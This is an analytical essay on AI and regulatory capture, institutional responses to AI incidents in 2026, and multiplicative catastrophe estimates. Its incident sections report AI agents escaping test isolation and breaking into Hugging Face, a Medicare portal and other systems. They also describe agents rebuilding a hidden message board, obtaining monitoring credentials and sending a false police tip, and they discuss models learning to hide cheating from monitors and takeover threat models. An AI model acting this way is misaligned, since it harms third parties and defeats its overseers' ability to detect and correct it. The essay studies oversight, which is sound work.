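Some local officials say AI is wasting their time. The vice mayor of Vacaville, California, complained that AI-generated requests for public records were delaying the city's answers to residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). State law gives agencies ten days to respond to such requests. In August 2026 the legislature passed SB 1159, a bill that would free agencies from having to treat messages from AI as if people had sent them. It would also ban knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted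 an agency. CiviClick says it supports the bill.

### Does cheaper reading cancel cheaper writing?

Agencies can use AI too. Last year British officials reviewing the water industry used Consult, the government's own tool, to sort more than 50,000 responses into themes. The government says the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Reading 50,000 responses at three minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

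Computing cost about half a penny per response. At that price, a company can't stop an agency from working just by sending it more text. But 22 hours of checking comes to less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. They could check whether the themes made sense and whether a sample of responses belonged in them. A rare but important warning in one response could still have ended up under the wrong theme, or under none.

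Sorting also doesn't show who wrote a response. If the South Coast board had used Consult, it would have learned more quickly that thousands of emails contained objections to the cost of heaters, but not whether thousands of people held that view. The emails mattered mainly as a sign of public opinion, and counting them faster would not have revealed which signatures were false.

Technical arguments need to be checked as well as sorted, because they are right or wrong whoever sends them. Suppose a company's AI produces 100 distinct objections to a safety test, and an expert needs half a day to check each one. Software can sort them in minutes, but checking them would still take 50 days of expert work. The agency may not be able to skip that work, because a court can overturn a US rule that the agency hasn't reasonably explained. AI could also help with the checking, but an agency that relied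 on it would have to trust the model's technical judgement as well as its sorting.

Using AI to read comments can therefore offset the use of AI to write them when the problem is volume, but only partly when someone has to judge the content. It does little about false identities, for which there are simpler remedies. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests letting every citizen say one thing. The South Coast district is considering a system to verify that a person is behind each comment, and its Bay Area counterpart may take comments through a website instead of by email. Each of these steps would also make commenting a little harder for real people, and a company with a big budget can help its supporters through the process more easily than a neighbourhood group can.

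AI can also help governments notice mistakes that benefit an industry. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found an error in gambling legislation that had let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Lobbyists could use the same kind of tool to find such loopholes, but they have always had an incentive to pay people to look for them, while most citizens haven't.

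### Writing rules with a company's model

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica cited department records and interviews with six employees. Salon's republished version, *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), quotes the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, telling a meeting, "We want good enough." He hoped to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and said Gemini's part shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it hadn't yet published.

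Officials apparently thought AI could do 80% to 90% of the work that lawyers and policy experts usually do on a rule. The main worry in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) is that the department seemed to accept the legal and practical risks to write rules faster. Employees feared that their job would be to proofread what the AI wrote. If they were right, the department could gradually lose its expertise in writing rules.

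Former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn rules written with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. A badly reasoned safety rule might not survive a lawsuit, so a company that dislikes the rule would gain from the poor draft without having lobbied for it. Bad reasoning can also hurt industry, because when an agency's explanation for repealing a safety rule fails in court, the old rule stays.

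The administration wanted faster rules, and nothing in the reports suggests that Google influenced their content, so this isn't capture by Google. But Google does have a conflict of interest, because its parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, whose self-driving cars the department regulates. If Gemini drafted a rule on self-driving cars, a slight bias toward Waymo's approach might look like ordinary technical judgement. Google wouldn't have to intend the bias, since a model could pick it up from its training data. Ten years ago, a supplier of word-processing software had no comparable way to affect a rule.

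*Infrastructural capture* would go further, making an agency too dependent on a company's systems to act against it. Few organisations have the enormous computing power needed to build advanced AI, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that this concentration leaves others as clients or "rule-takers". Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from a supplier could alter a government's decisions.

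The clearest test so far is evidence against capture. In early 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use" of its model Claude, but Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the government set a public deadline of 27 February. That day the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and the secretary of war designated the company a supply chain risk. The government was also drafting purchasing rules that would require AI suppliers to grant it irrevocable rights to any lawful use.

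A government that can drop a major supplier within a day is hardly captured by that supplier. But this government could turn to other companies, and it would have had less room to act if they had all opposed it together, for instance over a law that applied to the whole industry. The dispute was also about the government's freedom to use AI, and officials who will fight a supplier over that may still be reluctant to regulate AI safety.

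Dependence could also help officials who want to serve an industry. Normally, they have to persuade many of an agency's employees to favour certain companies, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. If an AI system reviewed decisions by fixed criteria instead, a new leader could keep revising a decision until it passed (Peterson 2026, *AI Governance under Political Turnover*).

Peterson builds a mathematical model in which one government adopts such a system and a possibly hostile successor inherits it. At first, standard criteria and good records make abuse easier to catch. Once the system reliably catches blatant violations, making the review more standardised and easier to audit can increase the risk of abuse, because insiders learn where the line is. Later governments may find the system hard to remove. Peterson focuses on politicians who want to weaken democracy, but an appointee who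 wanted to help his old employer could use the same method.

This is a problem for Caputo's proposal that courts defer to agencies that audit their AI to a set standard. It suggests keeping some reviewers whose decisions an insider can't test in advance, such as people chosen at random from another office. It isn't a reason to abandon audits, and Peterson doesn't call for that. The model uses no data from real agencies, so it can't show how large the danger is.

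### Who knows enough to advise the government

Officials who know little about AI need advice, but the people who know most usually work for AI companies. Even officials who recognize their own ignorance may have no disinterested expert to ask. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make regulatory capture more likely in technology than in most industries.

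Companies can exploit this by withholding information. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also steer the debate toward subjects they know more about. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about statistics that the military produces and understands better.

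Hiring works similarly. One expert expected that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if nobody has offered her anything.

More capable AI probably worsens the lack of independent expertise, because the most capable models have cost more to build. Universities can't afford the computing power to study large models on their own, so academics depend on companies for it. That dependence may influence which questions they study, even if it never changes their answers. METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a lot when a company lets them in, but also that the company decides how much of it the public sees.

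Legislators can change some of this. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Agencies could also hire their own engineers and pay them well. Neither measure requires making AI less capable, which suggests that policy accounts for much of the problem.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, doubts that AI companies would be the main danger to a central regulator. It says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that many other groups would try to influence the regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have jobs or income to protect from AI. Pressure from several sides should make it harder for any one industry to control the regulator. But a teachers' union can't tell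 the regulator whether a new model hides a dangerous ability, and few people outside the AI companies can.

### What the money bought in the 2026 midterms

In 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* predicted that a few companies with a great deal at stake would lobby more, and that this would increase capture. The first half has come true. Two networks of political groups, both funded largely with technology money, spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

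| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its arm Public First Action |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

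Leading the Future had the better success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, about half the $15 million that Public First spent supporting him.

That victory may have hurt the group in other ways. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor later distanced himself from the group. Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. An analysis The Intercept published days before the vote found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

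The money also did not always buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned against technology companies did well.

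The money may still have had an effect. Preventing a new law is easier than passing one, which requires approval from both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to introduce a bill, and election results wouldn't show that. The best evidence would be bills that legislators drafted and then dropped.

This spending depended on what AI systems can do only in that capable systems make their owners rich. The cryptocurrency industry's main political group, Fairshake, spent $166 million in the same elections, more than both AI networks combined. Advances in AI may also have hurt the AI industry's campaigns by giving voters reasons to resist them. Public worry grew during a year of AI-enabled hacking and protests against data centres.

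Public First's money could also lead to capture. If candidates backed by Anthropic's money write strict rules, those rules might serve the public, favor Anthropic over its rivals, or do both. A company's support for or opposition to regulation doesn't show whether it has captured its regulators.

### When companies support a law

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on independent AI audits, both of which OpenAI and Anthropic had backed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent auditors to check whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

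The companies' support is some evidence, though not proof, that the laws are weak, because companies seldom support a law that they expect to hurt them badly. Wei and colleagues heard several explanations for why a company might want regulation, including sincere concern about safety and a desire to turn what it already does into law, so that it has little to change while its competitors have to catch up. A company that already works with outside evaluators could support audits for either reason, or both.

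Companies may also be less friendly to regulation than they appear in public. Wei and colleagues say this of many companies that support regulation, and *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025) reports the same impression, though it relies on public information. In the same month, heads of AI companies met President Trump to endorse an approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Companies can consistently support both state audits and federal self-regulation, but doing so suggests that they weren't asking for the strictest rules they could get.

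Still, the companies' support for the laws does not by itself meet either of Wei and colleagues' conditions for capture. The laws would have to be worse for the public than what California would otherwise have passed, and the companies would have to be the reason. A law can benefit both a company and the public, as food inspection benefits both honest butchers and their customers.

The details of the audits will be better evidence of capture than the companies' past support for the laws. If companies can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds many faults may lose customers, so the state's independence standards will have to be strong enough to prevent that. Five years of audits that never delayed or changed a release would be a bad sign, unless people outside the system also found few faults. If audits regularly uncovered problems that the companies had missed or concealed,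 that past support would hardly matter.

California's government doesn't act as if the industry controlled it. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI had supported two of the state's laws, but that didn't prevent the lawsuit. A court has yet to decide whether the allegation is true.

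### How to recognise AI-aided capture

Detecting capture that AI makes easier means looking for both a decision that is bad for the public and a contribution from AI that money and contacts couldn't have made. AI's contribution would look different on each route to capture.

| Route | Sign of ordinary lobbying | Sign that AI is making capture easier |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Copies of a few letters, or many letters from people who confirm they sent them | Thousands of different letters from few real people, followed by a change in the decision |
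| Suppliers | An agency's AI-assisted drafts treat its supplier and the supplier's rivals alike | The drafts favour the supplier, and officials don't correct them |
| Information | Agencies with their own experts and agencies without them fall behind at about the same rate | Agencies that rely on companies fall further behind with each generation of models |
| Money | AI companies get their way about as often as other industries that spend as much | They get their way more often, and other explanations such as public opinion don't account for it |

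The comments would be the easiest to study. If the South Coast district starts verifying senders, researchers could compare its comments and votes with those of districts that still accept any email. A sharp drop in opposition would suggest that many earlier comments weren't genuine, although some real people would also give up if they had to prove who they are. To find out whether AI had mattered, the researchers would need CiviClick's records of how it produced the letters. Unlike a journalist, an investigator could demand those records.

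An agency could test its supplier's model before using it on a real rule. It might ask Gemini and several competitors' models to draft the same rule on self-driving cars, remove the models' names, and have engineers mark every choice that would help one manufacturer over another. Repeating the test with older versions would show whether any slant grows as models improve. The engineers should also record how long they took to find each biased choice, because a more capable model might be no more biased than its predecessor but much better at making its choices look reasonable.

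## Whether AI incidents make institutions respond better

Capable AI could also strengthen oversight through *warning incidents*, which are visible AI failures, short of catastrophe, that could prompt institutions to act. For example, a company that wouldn't slow down because of a theoretical argument may do so after its own system breaks into another company's servers.

Warning incidents happen mostly when systems are misaligned, which is when forecasters want to know whether institutions will cope. Several happened in 2026. AI companies responded within weeks by changing how they monitor their own systems, while governments mostly opened investigations and announced laws they had not yet passed.

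### Why a warning might not be enough

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the term "warning shots" for misaligned attempts to gain power by systems still weak enough for people to correct. He says people should be very worried if early AI agents lie to them, break out of contained environments, access resources without permission or tamper with their own rewards. He would rather see such failures early, because weaker systems are easier to control and because researchers and governments then have more time to work out what the failures mean.

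Some people expect warnings to be enough as long as AI improves gradually. Carlsmith thinks this is overoptimistic, for three reasons.

- Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.
- More capable systems may produce fewer warnings even if they are no better aligned, because they can predict which attempts people would notice and stop.
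- Some developers will carry on despite the warnings, because they think the risk is small or want the profit. Cautious developers then come under pressure to keep up.

He finds the history of climate change sobering. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be quicker and easier to trace to its cause, which would make it easier to act on.

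*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes how an accident could lead the world to ban research into more powerful AI. The accident could convince governments that the danger is real and give rival countries something obvious to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused it. But people would have to see that an AI system was clearly responsible, and that its developer couldn't have prevented the accident with a small adjustment.

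Larger accidents are more likely to cause a ban if they happen, but they are less likely to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small accident has a 90% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then causing a ban. For an accident that destroys a city, the chances are 10% and 30%, and for one that kills half of humanity, they are 0.5% and 90%. The accident that destroys a city then adds three percentage points to the chance of a ban, and the other two add less than one each.

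Some historical evidence supports each side. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear reactors much harder to build in the United States, although it injured nobody. But no country has banned cars, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that preventing one AI disaster could lead to a worse one later, and they illustrate this with a hypothetical story. In 2030, an AI system tries to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI research. By 2040, developers have built a system that can get past the old safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

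They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing an accident avoids its harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. But they think safety researchers should put some effort into *accident leveraging*, using accidents and near-accidents to win restrictions on dangerous research. This gives them some sympathy for laws that hold companies liable after an accident, rather than licences that might prevent it.

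The story depends on nobody treating the failed attack of 2030 as a warning. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that a near-accident might be enough to cause a ban. A developer whose safeguard had saved a city could publish the evidence, and governments could learn the same lesson without the city being destroyed. So the story is a better argument for making companies disclose near-accidents than for doing less to prevent accidents.

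### The incidents of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test on computers that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and they went looking for answers outside. No human told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

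According to the consultancy Sibenco, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, after the company mistakenly gave the models internet access. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April.

The Medicare incident came to light last, although it happened before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. When it couldn't get some of the data, it broke into an old statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

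| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew | Developer disclosed it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | The government ordered a rapid review |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and in the United States the break-in took place on 18 June.

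OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents going online without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but the people leading the repair didn't know the board existed. On 8 July, the day the team finished rebuilding the service, the agents set up a new board and got back online.

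The early signs were visible, and people could have interpreted them without superhuman intelligence. One team had information that another team needed, and staff repaired the damage without understanding its cause. This repair is much like Carlsmith's quick fix, and the incident supports the view that older organisational weaknesses are to blame for poor oversight.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

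The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Staff missed warnings in May and June, before that period, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of them.

### One warning uncovers others

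The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search billions of agent runs for similar behaviour, and it found the Medicare break-in. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An Anthropic manager told a parliamentary hearing that the company had also searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

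This is good evidence that a visible failure can make institutions better at noticing others. It is also evidence that they were bad at it before. If Hugging Face hadn't caught the intruders, many of those 100 organisations might still not know about their own.

The discovery of the Medicare break-in didn't lead to quick action. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and another 29 before it told the agency that runs Medicare. The prime minister's office found out nine days later. OpenAI therefore accounted for about 83 days of the 92-day delay.

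OpenAI reported the break-in by emailing a public mailbox for security tips, which agency staff checked once a day. Its legal and security teams had used AI to help write the email, though people checked the final version. Nine days before the email, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister without mentioning the break-in, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

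The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the weakness in its portal. Australia's audit office, ANAO, found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". Capable AI caused this incident, but the delay in noticing the email would have slowed the response to a human hacker just as much.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI already had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during the tests that led to the attack. The company now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned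 from the attack.

A new rule for severe alerts may matter as much as the software. Staff now have 30 minutes to confirm that such an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. If staff follow the rule, OpenAI should be better at deciding in time, even when nobody yet understands what an agent is doing.

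One case so far suggests that OpenAI has become faster at reporting incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian hearing that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had taken about four weeks to tell the government what it already knew. But by the time of the faster notification, OpenAI was facing angry politicians, so embarrassment may have contributed as much as the monitoring.

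OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September another research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

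The September pause gave engineers time to find and repair specific faults, but it was brief, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. The cancellation shows that a developer's safety staff can enforce a decision, at least once.

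It is harder to say whether the summer's incidents caused that decision. Agents had exceeded their authority in July too, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has tightened its alignment requirements since then. But OpenAI might have held the model back anyway, because business customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions. The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it had strong reasons not to wait longer.

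Both companies have said that pacing AI development would make sense. These statements don't improve anyone's competence unless the companies agree on what would make them slow down and who would check. Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause only months before the incidents.

The incidents continued in October, when Anthropic's models tried to access government sites and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Better monitoring would also lead the companies to catch more incidents, so these don't prove that the companies had learned nothing.

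### What governments changed

The table starts with the responses that did most to raise competence and ends with those that have so far only signalled concern.

| Response | Effect on competence | Did the incidents cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring and rules for alerts | Better at noticing and at deciding in time | Yes |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Time to find and fix faults | Yes |
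| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | A failed test stopped a release | Perhaps in part |
| US subpoenas | Investigators can demand evidence, with no result yet | Alabama's, yes; the federal inquiry reportedly began earlier |
| Australia's planned regulator | None until parliament passes a law | Partly |
| Companies' statements about pacing | None so far | Probably |

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards from both companies in October. The FTC also reportedly planned to seek testimony from top executives. Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, so a legal power to demand documents could make overseers much better at noticing problems. But the FTC was looking for violations of consumer protection law, and its findings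 may not show whether a model is safe.

Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so the inquiry can't be wholly a response to the attack. The attack may still have made it broader or more urgent. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack in August, and eight state attorneys general sued the company under consumer protection laws in October.

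The White House also assembled a task force on AI that includes the FTC chairman. Engadget wrote that it seemed more concerned with keeping American industry ahead than with regulation. A company that ignores a warning has little to fear from the task force, or from the self-regulation that heads of AI companies had endorsed with President Trump in September.

Australia has promised to go further. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced a regulator that could fine companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

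Not all of this was a response to the break-in. The government had announced in July that it would legislate national AI standards, two months before it learned what had happened to Medicare. The incident probably explains the emphasis on fast reporting and the proposed changes to criminal law, since both address problems it exposed, but the rest might have happened anyway.

Little of Australia's response is in force yet. The published review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements, but it doesn't create a duty to report or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The timetable also seems to have slipped. In September a minister hoped to introduce AI safety bills before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate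 AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies can still decide whether to report a break-in by their AI agents, though OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report one.

A regulator will also need people who can test an AI model and investigate an incident. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked how the government's plan provided for them. Even if an incident leads a parliament to create an agency within a year, the agency may still lack trained staff.

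No country banned research into more powerful AI, which is roughly what Cappelen and colleagues would have predicted. AI systems clearly caused these incidents, but the damage was small, and OpenAI could point to specific things to fix. For example, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. That finding is useful, but it also makes it easier to see the attack as a mistake in the test setup rather than a reason to stop building such models.

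### If failures become harder to see

OpenAI's agents were easy to understand once somebody looked, because they often wrote out their plans. One described its own actions as "arguably unauthorized". Monitoring depends on this openness. OpenAI says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and the company now tests how well monitors can detect misbehaviour in its models.

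Future models may cheat less openly. If OpenAI trains its models on the failures it has detected, they could learn to stop cheating, or only to hide the signs that gave it away. A lower rate of detected cheating would be consistent with either outcome. Carlsmith has the same worry about lying. OpenAI is trying to avoid the problem by also rewarding models that stop safely or report that a task is impossible, which gives them an alternative to cheating.

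Monitors can also fail because agents interfere with them. In July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though Axios doesn't report that they used the credentials to hide. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The better agents are at finding such weaknesses, the less a company can rely on visible incidents for warning.

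The number of reported incidents could then be misleading. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 serious incidents in one year and staff notice half of them. Three years later the agents cause 300, but staff notice only a tenth. Reported incidents have fallen from 50 to 30, so the company seems to be getting safer, but unnoticed incidents have risen from 50 to 270.

Planting faults would help here too. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from isolated computers, so it could publish the share of these attempts that staff caught without being told to expect them. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether warnings were becoming rarer because the models behaved better or because people noticed less. A reporting duty like the one Australia plans can't show this, since a company can report only the incidents it has noticed.

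## How much the link changes a catastrophe estimate

Two published estimates of the risk from AI multiply the probabilities of several steps. Neither formally assumes that the steps are independent, because each probability supposes that the earlier steps have happened. So the formula still works if AI weakens its overseers. But the estimates could be wrong if the people who chose the probabilities were picturing today's institutions instead of the ones that will exist alongside much more capable AI.

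### Two published estimates

Carlsmith divides the danger into six premises about what happens by 2070. Each percentage assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
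| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the premises.

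Institutions affect at least three of these probabilities. Regulation and liability discourage companies from deploying doubtful systems. A good response to early warnings may prevent the trillion dollars of damage, and if the damage happens anyway, governments and companies may still contain it.

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead. In their model humanity has four layers of protection, and it survives if any one of them works:

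- AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard.
- People ban research into extremely powerful AI.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Its goals would lead it to, but people reliably detect and disable such systems.

The probability of catastrophe is the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A "moderate optimist" who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working gets 6.25%. Catastrophe here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a loss of human autonomy, over a period of a few thousand years.

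They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, and say that survival depends partly on whether the holes in one slice are independent of the holes in the others. Conditional probabilities can account for this, but only if the forecaster fully imagines that the earlier layers have failed. Carlsmith warns that this is hard, so people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. As a partial check, he reduced his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement isn't very reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

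### Two ways to get the number wrong

Suppose the next generation of AI is equally likely to be moderately or highly capable, and that a forecaster has these invented figures:

| | Misaligned system | Institutions fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| High capability | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Average | 40% | 50% | 24% |

The chance that a system is misaligned and institutions also fail is 24%. Multiplying the two average probabilities gives only 20%, because it ignores that both failures are more likely when capability is high. Three-quarters of the misaligned systems are highly capable, so institutions fail in 60% of the cases where a system is misaligned. The chance of misalignment is 40%, and 40% × 60% is 24%.

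Another forecaster might assume that institutions will go on failing 30% of the time, as they do with today's moderately capable systems. She gets 40% × 30%, or 12%, which is half the correct 24%. Eight of the 12 missing percentage points come from ignoring the rise in the average failure rate from 30% to 50%. The other four come from ignoring that the two failures tend to occur together at high capability. Someone who multiplies the averages misses only those four points.

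A forecaster who worries about hidden correlations should therefore first check which institutions her failure rate is based on. If she took it from how regulators cope with current models, correcting for correlation alone will leave most of the error.

The direct link could also be positive. The table below compares the methods under three assumptions, with everything at moderate capability as before.

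| What happens at high capability | Right answer | Averages multiplied | Today's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weakens institutions, which fail 70% of the time | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| AI strengthens institutions, which fail 10% of the time | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| AI weakens institutions, and misaligned systems raise their failure rate to 85% | 28.5% | 22% | 12% |

If AI strengthens institutions, multiplying the averages gives too high an estimate, because most misaligned systems then appear where institutions are strongest. Using today's failure rate again causes a larger error, giving twice the correct estimate.

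In the last row, misaligned systems also act against their overseers. The extra 4.5 points belong in the total, but they should be counted as a danger of misalignment.

### Adding the link to the published figures

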